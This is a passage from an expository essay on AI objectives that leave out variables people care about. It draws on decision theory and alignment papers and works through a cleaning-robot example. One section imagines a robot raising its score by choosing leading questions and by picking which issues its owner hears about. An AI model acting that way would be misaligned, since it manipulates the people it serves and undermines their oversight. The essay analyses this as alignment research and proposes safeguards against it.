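The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues point out that an owner might care about something as abstract as comfort and not know how to demonstrate it. The robot also learned each feature from a fixed description of its surroundings, consisting of 27 numbers for positions and the rotation of its hand. If two situations have the same description, no number of traces can teach the robot to tell them apart.

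For new features in general, the larger limitation is that the process starts only when someone objects. In the coffee example, a person pushed the robot's arm because they saw the coffee above the laptop. If the robot were slowly damaging something that nobody could see, no one would push the arm, and the process would not start.

### The candidates have to come from somewhere

A prior over objectives is itself defined over some set of features, so it can omit a feature that matters, just as a single objective can. Designers who leave vases out of the objective may also leave them out of every candidate objective, and the robot will then be certain that vases don't matter, however uncertain it is about other features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says it assumes only that the system can do Bayesian inference over the space of true rewards, but that inference requires a prior over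 the space.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. In their example, each square is described by its colour: the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Suppose every candidate objective is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue light. An objective that penalizes both lava and grass must give negative weights to red and green. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so that objective also penalizes the target. None of the robot's candidate objectives is right, even though it can perceive every difference that Alice cares about.

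One reply is to define the candidate objectives over raw observations, as in the harder lava tests, where the robot became cautious about terrain nobody had named. The designers then have to foresee only what the robot needs to perceive, not every concept. But a system that later gains a new sensor, or infers things it can't observe directly, will again have features the prior doesn't cover. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* leaves open how agents should update when the definition of the state of the world changes.

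Armstrong responds by giving up the complete prior. On AXRP, he called a ready-made prior "a bit of a cheat" and said that getting the right extension among the candidates was harder than choosing it. He thinks most of the problem is solved if a system is unsure whether its objective refers to videos of happy people or actual happy people.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that a system could generate candidate objectives without something like a prior. The world constantly produces situations that are new in some way. The Bitcoin blockchain, for example, gets longer nearly every day. Someone who has so far wanted a high bank balance might want one however long the blockchain gets, or might want a low balance as soon as the blockchain passes its present length. Both objectives fit every past case, but a cautious robot can't satisfy both.

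Armstrong answered that strange candidates should largely cancel out. If a person has always given something a value of 1, a sudden change to 0 is as plausible as a sudden change to 2, and the average of all three is still 1. Filan replied that the average of 1 and −1 is 0, which would leave the robot caring about nothing, and asked what makes one set of candidates more reasonable than the other. Armstrong cited simplicity, the fact that other human values don't reverse without a reason, and what people say about how they want their values to change.

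I think Filan's objection succeeds, because these appeals do amount to a prior, but it is less serious than it first seems. That people's values don't reverse for no reason is very general knowledge, and designers can supply it without ever having thought of vases.

### Questions that people can't answer

Asking works only if the person understands the question. The owner can say whether a vase matters, but may have no useful answer if the robot asks about an unnamed pattern in its sensor readings. A confused owner also answers less reliably, and in the vase example, asking stops being worthwhile once one answer in five is wrong.

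The CoinRun agent avoided part of this difficulty by showing pictures. The person choosing between them had to recognize a coin but didn't need to know anything about the agent's internal features. This works when the candidates differ in something visible. If they differ in whether a solvent will weaken the floorboards in ten years, two pictures of a clean floor won't help, and the robot has to explain the difference in terms the owner understands. The open-objective answer then depends on the same honest translation that Christiano and colleagues wanted from their reporter.

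A robot can misread the answer to even a clear question if it and its owner have different beliefs. Suppose the robot asks whether it may knock over the vase, and the owner says yes because they think it is the plastic one. The robot can see that it is porcelain. If it treats the answer as a fact about the owner's values, it will conclude that the owner doesn't mind losing porcelain vases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* acknowledges that its guarantees fail when the person and the system believe different things about the world, and leaves the problem to future work. A system that keeps learning new features will often have this problem, because it asks when it has noticed something its owner may not have.

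Armstrong doesn't expect asking people to be enough for very capable systems, and described it as a "practical stopgap" for current ones. He also mentioned longer-term options, including working out what people would say under better conditions and acting conservatively across the candidate objectives. What people would say under better conditions is itself a concept that the system would have to extend. To act conservatively, a robot that can't get a useful answer could, for instance, avoid any plan that its candidate objectives rate very differently. How much this limits the robot depends on how often such plans come up. It could clean around one strange object a month, but if it found a new distinction in every room, it might never get the floor clean.

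## The constructivist answer: there may be no fuller preference to be faithful to

A robot that asks its owner about a vase assumes that the owner already has a preference about it. Most of the other answers rely on the same assumption, since they involve preserving a preference, translating it or inferring it from evidence. On the constructivist answer, the owner may have had no preference about the vase until the question came up. In that case, the robot's old objective neither matched nor contradicted the owner's wishes about the vase, because the owner had none.

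### Shafer's critique of Savage

The statistician Glenn Shafer used this idea against Savage. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argued that people construct both their preferences and the small worlds in which they form them.

The argument starts from Savage's own point that the value of a car depends on later events. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), which summarizes Shafer's reasoning, gives the examples of losing one's driving licence or developing a health problem that makes driving difficult. If the buyer already has a probability and a utility for every such possibility, a more detailed analysis would give the car the same value.

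Shafer denied that people have all these numbers. Psychologists had spent three decades showing that people often violate Savage's postulates. Most theorists thought this didn't matter, since the postulates describe how people should choose, not how they do. Shafer replied that Savage's case for the postulates relies on factual assumptions, and that the experiments had refuted them. A buyer asked for the utility of a car has to work it out, in whatever detail seems sensible at the time. If the next question distinguishes having a licence from losing it, the buyer has to work out new numbers, which may not average to the old one. Shafer called this "the problem of small worlds".

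Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot says a fast clean is worth 8 and a slow one 7. Later the owner considers the vase for the first time, and values a fast clean at 9 if the vase survives and −11 if it breaks. If the vase breaks 20 per cent of the time, the average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−11) = 5. Jeffrey's formula requires the value of a fast clean to equal this average, so the owner has to change at least one number. They could lower the 8 to 5, which makes the slow clean better, or decide that −11 was an overreaction and raise it to 4, which restores the average of 8 and keeps the fast clean ahead. If Shafer is right, there may be no earlier preference that determines which number should change.

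Shafer concluded that an expected utility calculation is only an argument by analogy. It compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, where the odds and prizes are known, and the comparison may or may not be convincing.

In a published reply, the statistician John Pratt disagreed, holding that choices at odds with expected utility are incoherent and that looking for some other rationality in them is "a waste of time". Shafer didn't think any one theory had the authority to define rationality. He saw both Bayesian theory and his own alternative, the theory of belief functions, as tools that might or might not give persuasive results in a particular problem. The book version, *Savage Revisited* (1988), credits Savage with helping to make subjective judgements of probability respectable, but argues that treating his theory as the only norm now holds back other methods.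 According to *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, many statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists also see the Bayesian approach as one imperfect method among many, while economists still treat it as the standard of rationality.

Even if Pratt is right about coherence, this may not help the owner much, because the owner can become coherent by changing either the 8 or the −11, and each change leads to a different plan.

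### Two questions, two preferences

The main evidence for Shafer's premise comes from experiments on preference reversals. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes how people often give systematically different answers when asked about their preferences in two ways that should be equivalent.

Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, reports an experiment in which college students compared two jobs. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of vacation, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. When the students chose directly between them, 75 per cent preferred Job B. The experimenters also asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of vacation exactly as attractive as Job A. Anyone who answers more than $36,500 must rank Job A above Job B, and by this measure only 25 per cent preferred Job B.

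One explanation is that people build a preference to suit the task. To choose between the jobs, they have to find a difference, so they give extra weight to the attribute they consider more important, which here was salary. Salary counts for less in matching, where they have to make the jobs equal. Engineers who wanted to learn how students trade money against time could therefore get opposite objectives from the two tasks, and surveying more students wouldn't show which was right.

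Some of what the students wanted stayed the same. They valued both money and vacation, and considered money more important. Kim calls these *background attitudes* and compares them to the meaning of the word "here", which refers to a particular place only when somebody says it. Designers can learn a person's background attitudes in advance, but those attitudes may not determine a choice the person has yet to face.

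### No preferences over whole worlds

Savage could reply that the grand world settles the matter, even if nobody can describe it. Kim argues that it doesn't, using the example of Carl, who can spend a small inheritance on a trip to the Maldives or invest it for a chance to climb Mount Everest.

Suppose Carl values Everest at 10, the Maldives at 4 and no trip at 0, and gives the investment an even chance of success. Investing is worth 5, so he decides to invest. Then it occurs to him that he could get to Everest and fail to reach the summit. He finds he would hate this and values it at −4. He still values reaching the summit at 10. If the two are equally likely, the Everest trip is worth 3 and investing is worth 1.5, so he chooses the Maldives.

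Thinking about the stock market or frostbite could change Carl's mind again. Kim argues that this can happen in any model simple enough for a person to understand, because there will always be possibilities Carl hasn't considered that affect how likely or appealing the others are. Just thinking about failure can also make him care more about success and less about adventure. No human being could take in a complete description of the world, so nobody has preferences about one. Kim contrasts this with chess, which has a best strategy even if nobody can compute it, whereas Carl has no complete set of preferences from which anyone could compute a best plan.

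The constructivist answer goes further than Savage's doubts. Savage agreed that nobody could plan for the grand world, but he still used grand-world preferences to define when a small world is a microcosm. If those preferences don't exist, there is nothing to compare a small world with.

The argument seems too strong for some cases. An owner whose vase was a gift from a friend who has since died would be upset to lose it, and would have been upset the day before the robot asked. People can have a stable tendency to react in a certain way without having thought about it. Kim's conclusion is more convincing when the reaction depends on how the subject comes up, as it did for the students. Designers could try to find out which kind of case they face by asking about the same thing in several ways.

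Shafer and Kim both propose that people should reason from goals. For Shafer, a goal is something a person decides to value whatever else happens. Kim's example is someone choosing between the subway and a taxi to get to a meeting on time. Relative to that goal, it doesn't matter if they arrive sweaty or lose a shoe, so a small model can include everything relevant. This works for people partly because they can drop a goal when it stops making sense. A robot with a fixed goal of moving a box, whatever else happens, will knock over a vase that is in its way.

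### When a longer look changes the decision

In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (1989) accepts that decisions are unstable and designs a way of reasoning that allows for it. Each analysis of a decision is an argument for doing something. The argument is *defeasible*, meaning that a better argument can defeat it, typically one based on all the same considerations and more.

Loui's example is a traveller who could rent an Alfa or a cheaper car. The cheaper car has a utility of 2. The traveller's department will pay for the Alfa with probability 0.4. If the traveller considers only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4. But the department's chairman will be unhappy about the Alfa. Taking this into account lowers the two values to 8 and −4, so the expected utility falls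 to 0.8 and the traveller should rent the cheaper car.

On Savage's view, the first figures should already have included the chairman's reaction, weighted by its probability, so mentioning it shouldn't change the choice. Loui doesn't require a valuation based on a few properties to equal the average over the properties it leaves out, and calls it "a fact of life" that considering more can change the decision. A third argument can then defeat the second and restore the original choice.

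Somebody still has to decide when to stop. Loui imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport, with no time to list every relevant consideration. Raiffa could answer by modelling the expected loss from leaving each one out. Loui would rather start with whatever comes to mind, refine the model later, and act on the best argument available when time runs out.

One worry is that such an agent could commit to one act and then find an argument for another, when doing both would guarantee a loss. Loui answers that nobody who had committed to the first act would take the second. That answer works for bets, but if the robot finds the better argument about the vase only after breaking it, it is too late to act on it. A robot that expects to change its mind therefore has a reason to prefer acts it can undo.

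Loui's method also needs someone to put a value on each new consideration. It adds up the contributions of an outcome's known properties unless somebody has stated an exception. The chairman's displeasure could change the decision because the traveller knew how much it mattered. If the robot discovers a feature that nobody has valued, the method has no number to add for that feature.

### When the answer is "I don't know"

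Wei Dai describes a similar gap in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. If people have anything like a utility function, it seems to cover only some of the situations they can describe. For the rest, their answer is "I don't know". Dai gives this answer to thought experiments about unimaginably large numbers of people, and asks how anyone should calculate expected utility when some of the values are missing.

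Sometimes the missing value cancels out. Suppose a fast clean is normally worth 9 and a slow one 7, but each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a situation the owner can't evaluate. If x stands for the missing value, the fast clean is worth 8.1 + 0.1x and the slow one 6.3 + 0.1x, so the fast clean is better by 1.8 whatever x is. But if only the fast clean carries the risk, the slow one is worth 7, and the fast clean is better only if x is above −11. If the owner really has no view of that situation, the robot can't find x by learning more about the owner's existing preferences.

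Dai adds that people may assign "essentially random" values to situations far outside their experience. This is harder for designers to handle than "I don't know", because a random answer can sound as definite as a considered one. A commenter on Dai's post suggests limiting AI systems to the range of decisions that people can already make sensibly, and gradually expanding that range. A cleaning robot, for example, could leave unfamiliar objects alone until its owner had formed a view about them.

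Most objectives have no way to record that a preference is missing. If the score includes only dust and minutes, the robot treats a whole vase and a broken one as equally good, just as it would if the designers had thought about vases and decided that they didn't matter. But if the designers never formed a preference about vases, the robot acts on an indifference that nobody chose. There is then no answer to whether the objective still matches what the designers want for vases, and someone has to decide what a broken vase is worth.

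### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also hold that people construct their preferences. On their account, people do so from reasons and values, and the preferences change over time and between contexts. They think a learned reward function can still work for a narrow task if people are willing to weigh everything involved on one scale. For systems with a wider role, they would replace the person's preferences with standards that suit the role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system take part in negotiating them.

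A human cleaner works somewhat like this. A cleaner who finds an unfamiliar object can follow the usual norms of the job, which are to leave belongings as they were and report any damage, without estimating how much the client values the object. These norms protect the vase even if the client has never thought about it, because people have already worked out how cleaners should treat belongings in general.

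A machine may learn to notice things that no norm covers. For example, a cleaning robot might find signs in household dust that someone is ill. Human cleaners have no settled rule about whether to mention this, because they can't usually detect it. The people affected would have to agree on a new norm, and the owner, the sick person and the robot's manufacturer might want different ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such conflicts. They would rather seek principles that all parties can accept than add up everyone's preferences, and they want different systems to follow different norms instead of one powerful system serving humanity as a whole.

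### Objectives in words

AI developers already state much of what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes its guidance for models around five values, beginning with faithfulness to what people intend. A person's instructions are usually the best evidence of what that person values, but OpenAI wants its more capable models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It keeps some fixed limits and human oversight. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) also relies mainly on judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent.

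This approach suits the constructivist view because a developer can write "take care of the owner's belongings" without assuming that the owner has already put a value on each one. A written instruction also handles new distinctions better than a formula does. A score based only on dust and minutes stays the same when a vase breaks, but the instruction about belongings covers the vase even though nobody listed it.

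But the system has to apply the words using its own concepts. Suppose the robot learns that vibration from its motor makes cracks in pottery glaze that are too fine for people to see. If it counts only visible harm as damage, it may crack every glaze in the house while following the instruction as it understands it. An objective stated in words therefore still depends on whether the system's learned concepts match the designers', perhaps more than a formula does, because words leave more to interpretation.

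Even a perfect match wouldn't settle every case. The designers' own concept of damage may not determine whether invisible cracks count, just as the programmers' concept of diamond didn't determine whether carbon-14 counted. If the owner has no view either, the robot's judgement about the cracks is a new decision made on the owner's behalf rather than an interpretation of an existing preference.

### Who frames the question?

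If people form preferences in response to questions, whoever asks can influence the result. Suppose the robot would get a higher score if its owner allowed fast cleaning, and most owners consider speed the main benefit of a robot. The experiment with the students suggests that asking owners to choose between a fast plan and a careful one will favour speed. Asking how many minutes they would give up to remove the risk to the vase may give the vase more weight. The robot could get the answer that raises its score by choosing which question to ask, without saying anything false.

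Armstrong and colleagues require that learning depend only on facts outside the system's control, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the owner had no preference before the question, the question's wording may help cause the answer. In that case, the requirement rules out learning from the answer unless someone other than the robot controls the wording.

If the owner had no preference before being asked, it is also harder to say what is wrong with a leading question, because the answer can't misreport a preference that didn't exist. A leading question could produce a false report only if the owner already had a preference.

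Defenders of the constructivist view can reply that a procedure may be fair even if there is no correct answer for it to find. When a contract doesn't cover an event neither side foresaw, a court may fill the gap with general rules that existed before the dispute. The court needn't pretend the parties had a hidden intention, and neither party can write the rule after seeing which result it prefers.

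Designers could restrict an AI system in a similar way. Someone other than the system could write the questions before anyone knows which answers would raise its score. That person could ask about each important choice in more than one form and allow "no preference" as an answer. If the answers conflicted, the system would follow a rule fixed in advance, such as protecting the vase until the owner has had time to think. When a decision affects several people, requiring their agreement would also make it harder for one of them to benefit from a slanted question.

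These safeguards would make it harder for the system to manipulate an owner's answers, but it may still influence which questions the owner gets. A robot that learns thousands of distinctions can ask about only a few of them. If the robot chooses which ones, the owner may answer several careful questions about vases and never hear that the cleaning solvent is weakening the floor.

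## First point of disagreement: whether omitted variables interact with the stated ones

An owner can answer only a limited number of questions, so designers want to know which omitted variables they can safely ignore. If removing dust doesn't affect the vase, and a broken vase doesn't change what a clean floor is worth, an objective that covers only dust and minutes still leads the robot to the right plan. Preferences over some variables are *separable* when they don't depend on the values of the others. Even when preferences over dust and minutes are separable from the state of the vase, the objective may lead to the wrong plan if faster cleaning breaks vases.

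### When the small-world choice survives

In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) compare two people who face the same decision. One is aware of everything relevant. The other considers only some of the events outside her control, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and only some of her own choices, such as whether to buy flood insurance for her house in Houston. Grant and Quiggin ask when her best choice is also part of the fully aware person's best plan.

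They give two conditions that are sufficient together. The first is about value. Let v be the utility of the consequences she considers and w the utility of those she doesn't. The utility of both together must have the form

U = v + w + k · v · w,

where k is a constant, and 1 + kv and 1 + kw are always positive. If k is zero, the two parts simply add up. If k is positive, each part makes the other matter more, and if k is negative, each makes the other matter less. The second condition is about belief. The events she considers must be statistically independent of the events she doesn't.

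To see why her choice survives, multiply the formula by k and add 1:

1 + kU = (1 + kv) · (1 + kw).

When two quantities are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values. Her choice among the acts she has considered changes only the first factor. She doesn't know the second factor, but it is positive and multiplies all her options equally, so it can't change which of them is best. If k is negative, a higher utility means a smaller product, so the same reasoning applies, but she looks for the smallest product. If k is zero, expected utility is the sum of two expectations, and she doesn't need independence.

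Grant and Quiggin's example is a person whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich she is, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. Her utility for a total of c dollars is 1 − e^(−αc), where α measures how much she dislikes risk. This fits the formula with k = −1. Suppose α is 0.01, and she can choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss that pays $120 on heads and nothing on tails. The sure $50 has a utility of 0.39 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.35, so she prefers the $50. She still prefers it if she then remembers an inheritance of $1,000.

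A person whose utility is the square root of her total money would also start by preferring the sure $50, which has an expected utility of 7.1 against 5.5 for the coin toss. With the extra $1,000, she would prefer the coin toss, at 32.54 against 32.40, because being richer makes her less worried about losing. Since the extra money changes her choice, her utility isn't separable in the required way.

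Independence matters even for the first person. If she has forgotten a side bet that pays her $120 whenever the same coin lands tails, taking the toss guarantees her $120, which makes it the better choice.

### Awareness that grows in stages

Grant and Quiggin extend the result to a person who becomes aware of new things in stages and never forgets the old ones. At each stage, the new consequences must combine with all the earlier ones by the same kind of formula, possibly with a different k, and the new events must be independent of the earlier ones. Her choices are then *sequentially consistent*, meaning that if she looks back on an old decision with her wider awareness, but sets aside any facts she has learned since, she still thinks it was the best one at the time. She only has to choose among the acts she has just become aware of.

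Suppose a cleaning robot learns that the office has plants and that it can water them. If the conditions hold, it can plan the watering separately and leave its cleaning plan unchanged. Telling a decision maker about further possibilities would then not improve her old decisions, and Grant and Quiggin conclude that an observer who knows more should not intervene. If the conditions fail, intervening may help her.

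They call the conditions "quite stringent", and the person who relies on them can't check them, because she would need to know what she has left out. In their framework she can't even be certain that she has left anything out, though she can infer it from experience. They suggest that she might then supplement expected utility with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

### What the conditions say about the vase

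In the first case, the cleaning robot passes. The office cat sometimes knocks the vase over at night, while the robot is charging. The owner would subtract 10 points for a broken vase, however clean the floor is, so k is zero. The robot's choice between a fast and a slow clean doesn't affect the cat, and the fast clean remains the better plan even if the vase is sure to break.

Suppose the omitted variable is whether guests come, and guests make a clean floor worth three times as much. Tonight the robot must load either a mop, which cleans the floor only if tomorrow is wet, or a vacuum bag, which works only if tomorrow is dry. The chance of a wet day is 0.6, so it loads the mop. In the formula, v is 1 for a clean floor, w is 1 if guests come, and k is 2. If guests are equally likely to come or not whatever the weather, a clean floor is worth 2 on average. Loading the mop then adds 0.6 × 2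 = 1.2 and loading the vacuum bag adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the mop is the right choice. But if guests come on every dry day and never on a wet one, the mop adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the bag adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Savage's independence condition fails here, and the same failure caused the trouble with Jones's convertible.

In the original vase problem, by contrast, the fast clean was the wrong plan because of the robot's own act. The cause wasn't the owner's values, which were just as separable there, or a correlation between two things that nature decides. In Grant and Quiggin's model, a considered act can't cause the unconsidered consequence, which depends only on unconsidered events and unconsidered acts. The model also assumes that the decision maker can combine any considered act with any unconsidered one. That assumption fails if the robot uses the same battery to clean the floor and water the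 plants, because a longer clean then leaves less power for watering.

### When raising one thing uses up another

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them. More of each attribute is always better, but requires more of a limited resource that all the attributes share. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The machine gradually changes the world to raise its score, and the model assumes nothing else about how it does so.

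In the recommendation example, four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being) share users' finite attention and screen space. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If no attribute can be negative, the best result is 5 for each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

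Their first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof takes two lines. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the score and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the optimization would not have converged.

That alone needn't be bad, since an unmentioned attribute might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which it is. For each level of utility, take the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level. The set is compact if, roughly, moving far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. They prove that every such set is compact if and only if optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually bring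 true utility down to any chosen level, however low, as long as some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

They also list conditions that guarantee compactness. One is separability, which means that true utility and resource costs are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Each further unit of an attribute must also add less utility for its cost than the one before, with the gain eventually shrinking to nothing, and its cost must never fall below some fixed minimum. Separability therefore helps to guarantee disaster in this paper, although it helped to protect the small-world choice in the other.

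### Ten hours of battery

Both can be right, as a small example shows. The robot has 10 hours of battery a week. It spends x = 4 hours on floors and y = 4 hours on plants, and 2 hours go unused. The true value of its work is √x + √y, so the first hour on either task does more good than the fifth. The designers now give it an objective that includes only floors.

| Hours on floors (x) | Hours on plants (y) | True value |
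|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the robot uses the idle hours first, the new objective seems to work at first, because the extra floor cleaning takes no time from the plants. After that, every additional hour on floors is an hour less for the plants. By the ninth hour the gain is gone, and at ten the owner is worse off than before the change. The best division would have been 5 hours each, for a value of 4.47.

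The values here are separable, with k equal to zero, so an hour on floors is worth the same to the owner however the plants are doing. If floors and plants had separate batteries, with at most 6 hours for one and 4 for the other, maximizing x alone would give floors 6 hours and leave the plants their 4, as Grant and Quiggin's result implies. The shared battery causes the harm. The two results don't conflict, because Grant and Quiggin's conditions rule out such sharing and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it. The question of whether the omitted variables interact with the stated ones is therefore ambiguous. They may interact in how the owner values them, in how they tend to occur together, or in how the system's actions affect them. The vase and the plants are both cases of the last kind, and a designer who asks only about the owner's values will miss them.

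### How bad does it have to get?

The main theorem doesn't strictly cover the battery case, because the value can't fall below zero. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound, though optimizing an incomplete objective can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also shows only that utility would fall if some unmentioned attribute could go low enough, which may not be possible in the real situation.

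Neth proposes a condition called "Actual Balance" that better describes the ordinary case. It holds when some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, it implies that fully optimizing the incomplete objective leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The battery case meets the condition, since the value started at 4 and is at most 3.16 when the plants get no hours.

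If the robot had started with only 2 hours on each task, the initial value would have been 2.83, and even the lopsided end state would have been an improvement. The objective can therefore harm a well-kept office even though it would help a neglected one.

Neth also measures the loss from maximizing floors alone in two ways. Compared with the best division, the loss is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31, so finding out and using the full objective would be worth up to 1.31. Compared with the starting point, the loss is 0.84, which the designers would have avoided by doing nothing.

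### Remedies that work on paper

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model help. The first is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute the objective doesn't mention. If the objective also values the mentioned attributes correctly, given the levels of the others, then every gain in score is an equal gain in true utility. In the battery case, the robot would have to leave 4 hours for the plants and stop at 6 for the floors, and the result, 4.45, is very close to the best possible. But a robot can only follow this rule if it can tell what it is affecting, including things nobody has named, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard that is. Inverse reward design's cautious planning is arguably a rough substitute.

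The second change is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two check-ins the machine could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The policy with the best worst case is therefore to switch it off at once. To avoid this, the paper assumes that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resources.

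Designers should then mention the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from one more unit of an attribute, divided by how much of the shared resource that unit uses. In the battery example, the sensitivity of floors or plants is 1/(2√x), where x is the number of hours spent on that task. At 8 hours on floors and 2 on plants, the sensitivities are 0.18 and 0.35, so the designers should change the objective to plants. If the objective mentions the most sensitive attributes, any gain in score close to the current state is provably a true gain. People can repeat such steps as long as the machine moves slowly enough for them to keep up. The guarantee stops holding when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before the machine reaches the best state.

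With both changes, the machine reaches the best state. At each step the objective includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others fixed. With three tasks at 2, 3 and 5 hours, for example, the robot would first even out the 2 and the 5, giving 3.5, 3 and 3.5, and then do the same with whichever two are furthest apart.

This is somewhat circular, because to know which attributes are most sensitive, designers have to know how utility responds to every attribute, and if they knew that, they could have written a complete objective. Neth makes this objection and suggests the more modest policy of optimizing until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better objective. People would only need to judge whether things are improving, but even that can be hard, since damage may appear late or have some other cause. The policy also assumes that the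 system will let people stop it.

Learning makes the speed condition harder to meet. People can switch the objective to plants only once they notice the plants wilting. A system that keeps discovering new ways to free up resources may move on from plants to something else before anybody reacts.

### Mentioning every attribute may not be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that designers would not be safe even if they could list every variable. In its model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world with increasing power. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if optimization, however it is carried out, eventually reduces expected human value to its lowest possible level, and *partially* catastrophic if expected human value ends at or below some chosen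 higher level. The question is how strict the test must be to exclude such agents.

In the first version, the world has finitely many states, and the agent passes if it disagrees with people about at most a certain share of them. One example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 is right about 75 per cent of the states and will still choose the crash. If people rate no state as perfect, one mistake of this kind is always enough to cause such a choice. Only a test that allows no disagreement will work, even for a junction with 20 switches, which has more than a million settings.

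The outlook improves if people would be fully satisfied with many different states. A catastrophic agent then has to underrate all of those states and overrate a terrible one. If 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, and people rate them with more than two grades, the agent has to be wrong about at least 101.

The second version has a continuous range of states, and the agent passes if it rarely disagrees with people by more than some tolerance. No test of this type is strict enough, because the agent's values can match human values nearly everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state that random sampling would probably miss. An optimizer searches for the state with the highest value, so it will find the spike.

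The third version builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and is the most relevant here. The agent cares about all the attributes people care about and wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues consider the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, if the attributes are bounded, partially catastrophic values of this kind exist exactly when one of those states is bad enough by human standards. In the battery case, those states are all the ways of using the full 10 hours, and the worst of them is worth 3.16. An agent maximizing 2x + y spends all 10 hours on the floors, even though its objective includes the plants. Adding the plants to the objective can therefore achieve nothing if their weight is too small.

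How much true value a mistaken objective loses depends on its shape as well as its weights. The objective 2√x + √y overrates floors by the same factor of two but has diminishing returns. It is highest at 8 hours for floors and 2 for plants, where the true value is 4.24. A designer who has just learned of a new feature and isn't sure how much it matters would do better with this form than with the first.

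These results show only that such agents can exist. Cross and colleagues say that they haven't shown such agents to be likely, and that the spike isn't a very natural set of values. Nobody has worked out how often real training would produce such an agent. In the third version, total catastrophe also requires an oddly shaped set of possible states. So passing a test of average agreement, or mentioning the right attributes, doesn't by itself rule out a bad result.

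### Capability as a hidden variable

How far along the table a system gets depends on how capable it is. If the cleaning robot could use idle battery time but couldn't reschedule the plants, it would stop at 6 hours and the owner would be pleased. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related general result about fixed objectives that score only outcomes. Other objectives score actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

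They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot whose controller is an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score would change the world beyond recognition. They define catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold between those two results. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe with a highly capable system would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, whether designers write the objective by hand or a system learns it from data. But limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes.

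The battery case has the same pattern on a small scale, and it suggests why experience can mislead. Designers who watched the robot go from 4 hours to 6 would have seen only improvement, and they could not have predicted from those results what happens at 9.

### Telling which case a real system is in

If somebody has thought of an omitted variable, designers can test by experiment whether the objective can safely ignore it. The fast clean remains the better plan as long as its extra risk to the vase is below 0.2. Designers could assign 100 rooms to each plan at random and count the breakages. If the fast plan broke 10 vases and the slow plan none, the true gap would very probably be under 0.2, and the objective could go on ignoring vases even if the exact risk were unknown. Random assignment also addresses one of Neth's worries, that something other than the optimization might be making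 things worse, because any such factor would affect both groups of rooms.

A test like this covers acts that affect the vase, but it wouldn't detect the problem with guests and the weather. For that, designers need to compare records to see whether a clean floor matters more on some days than on others, and whether the robot's forecasts distinguish those days from the rest.

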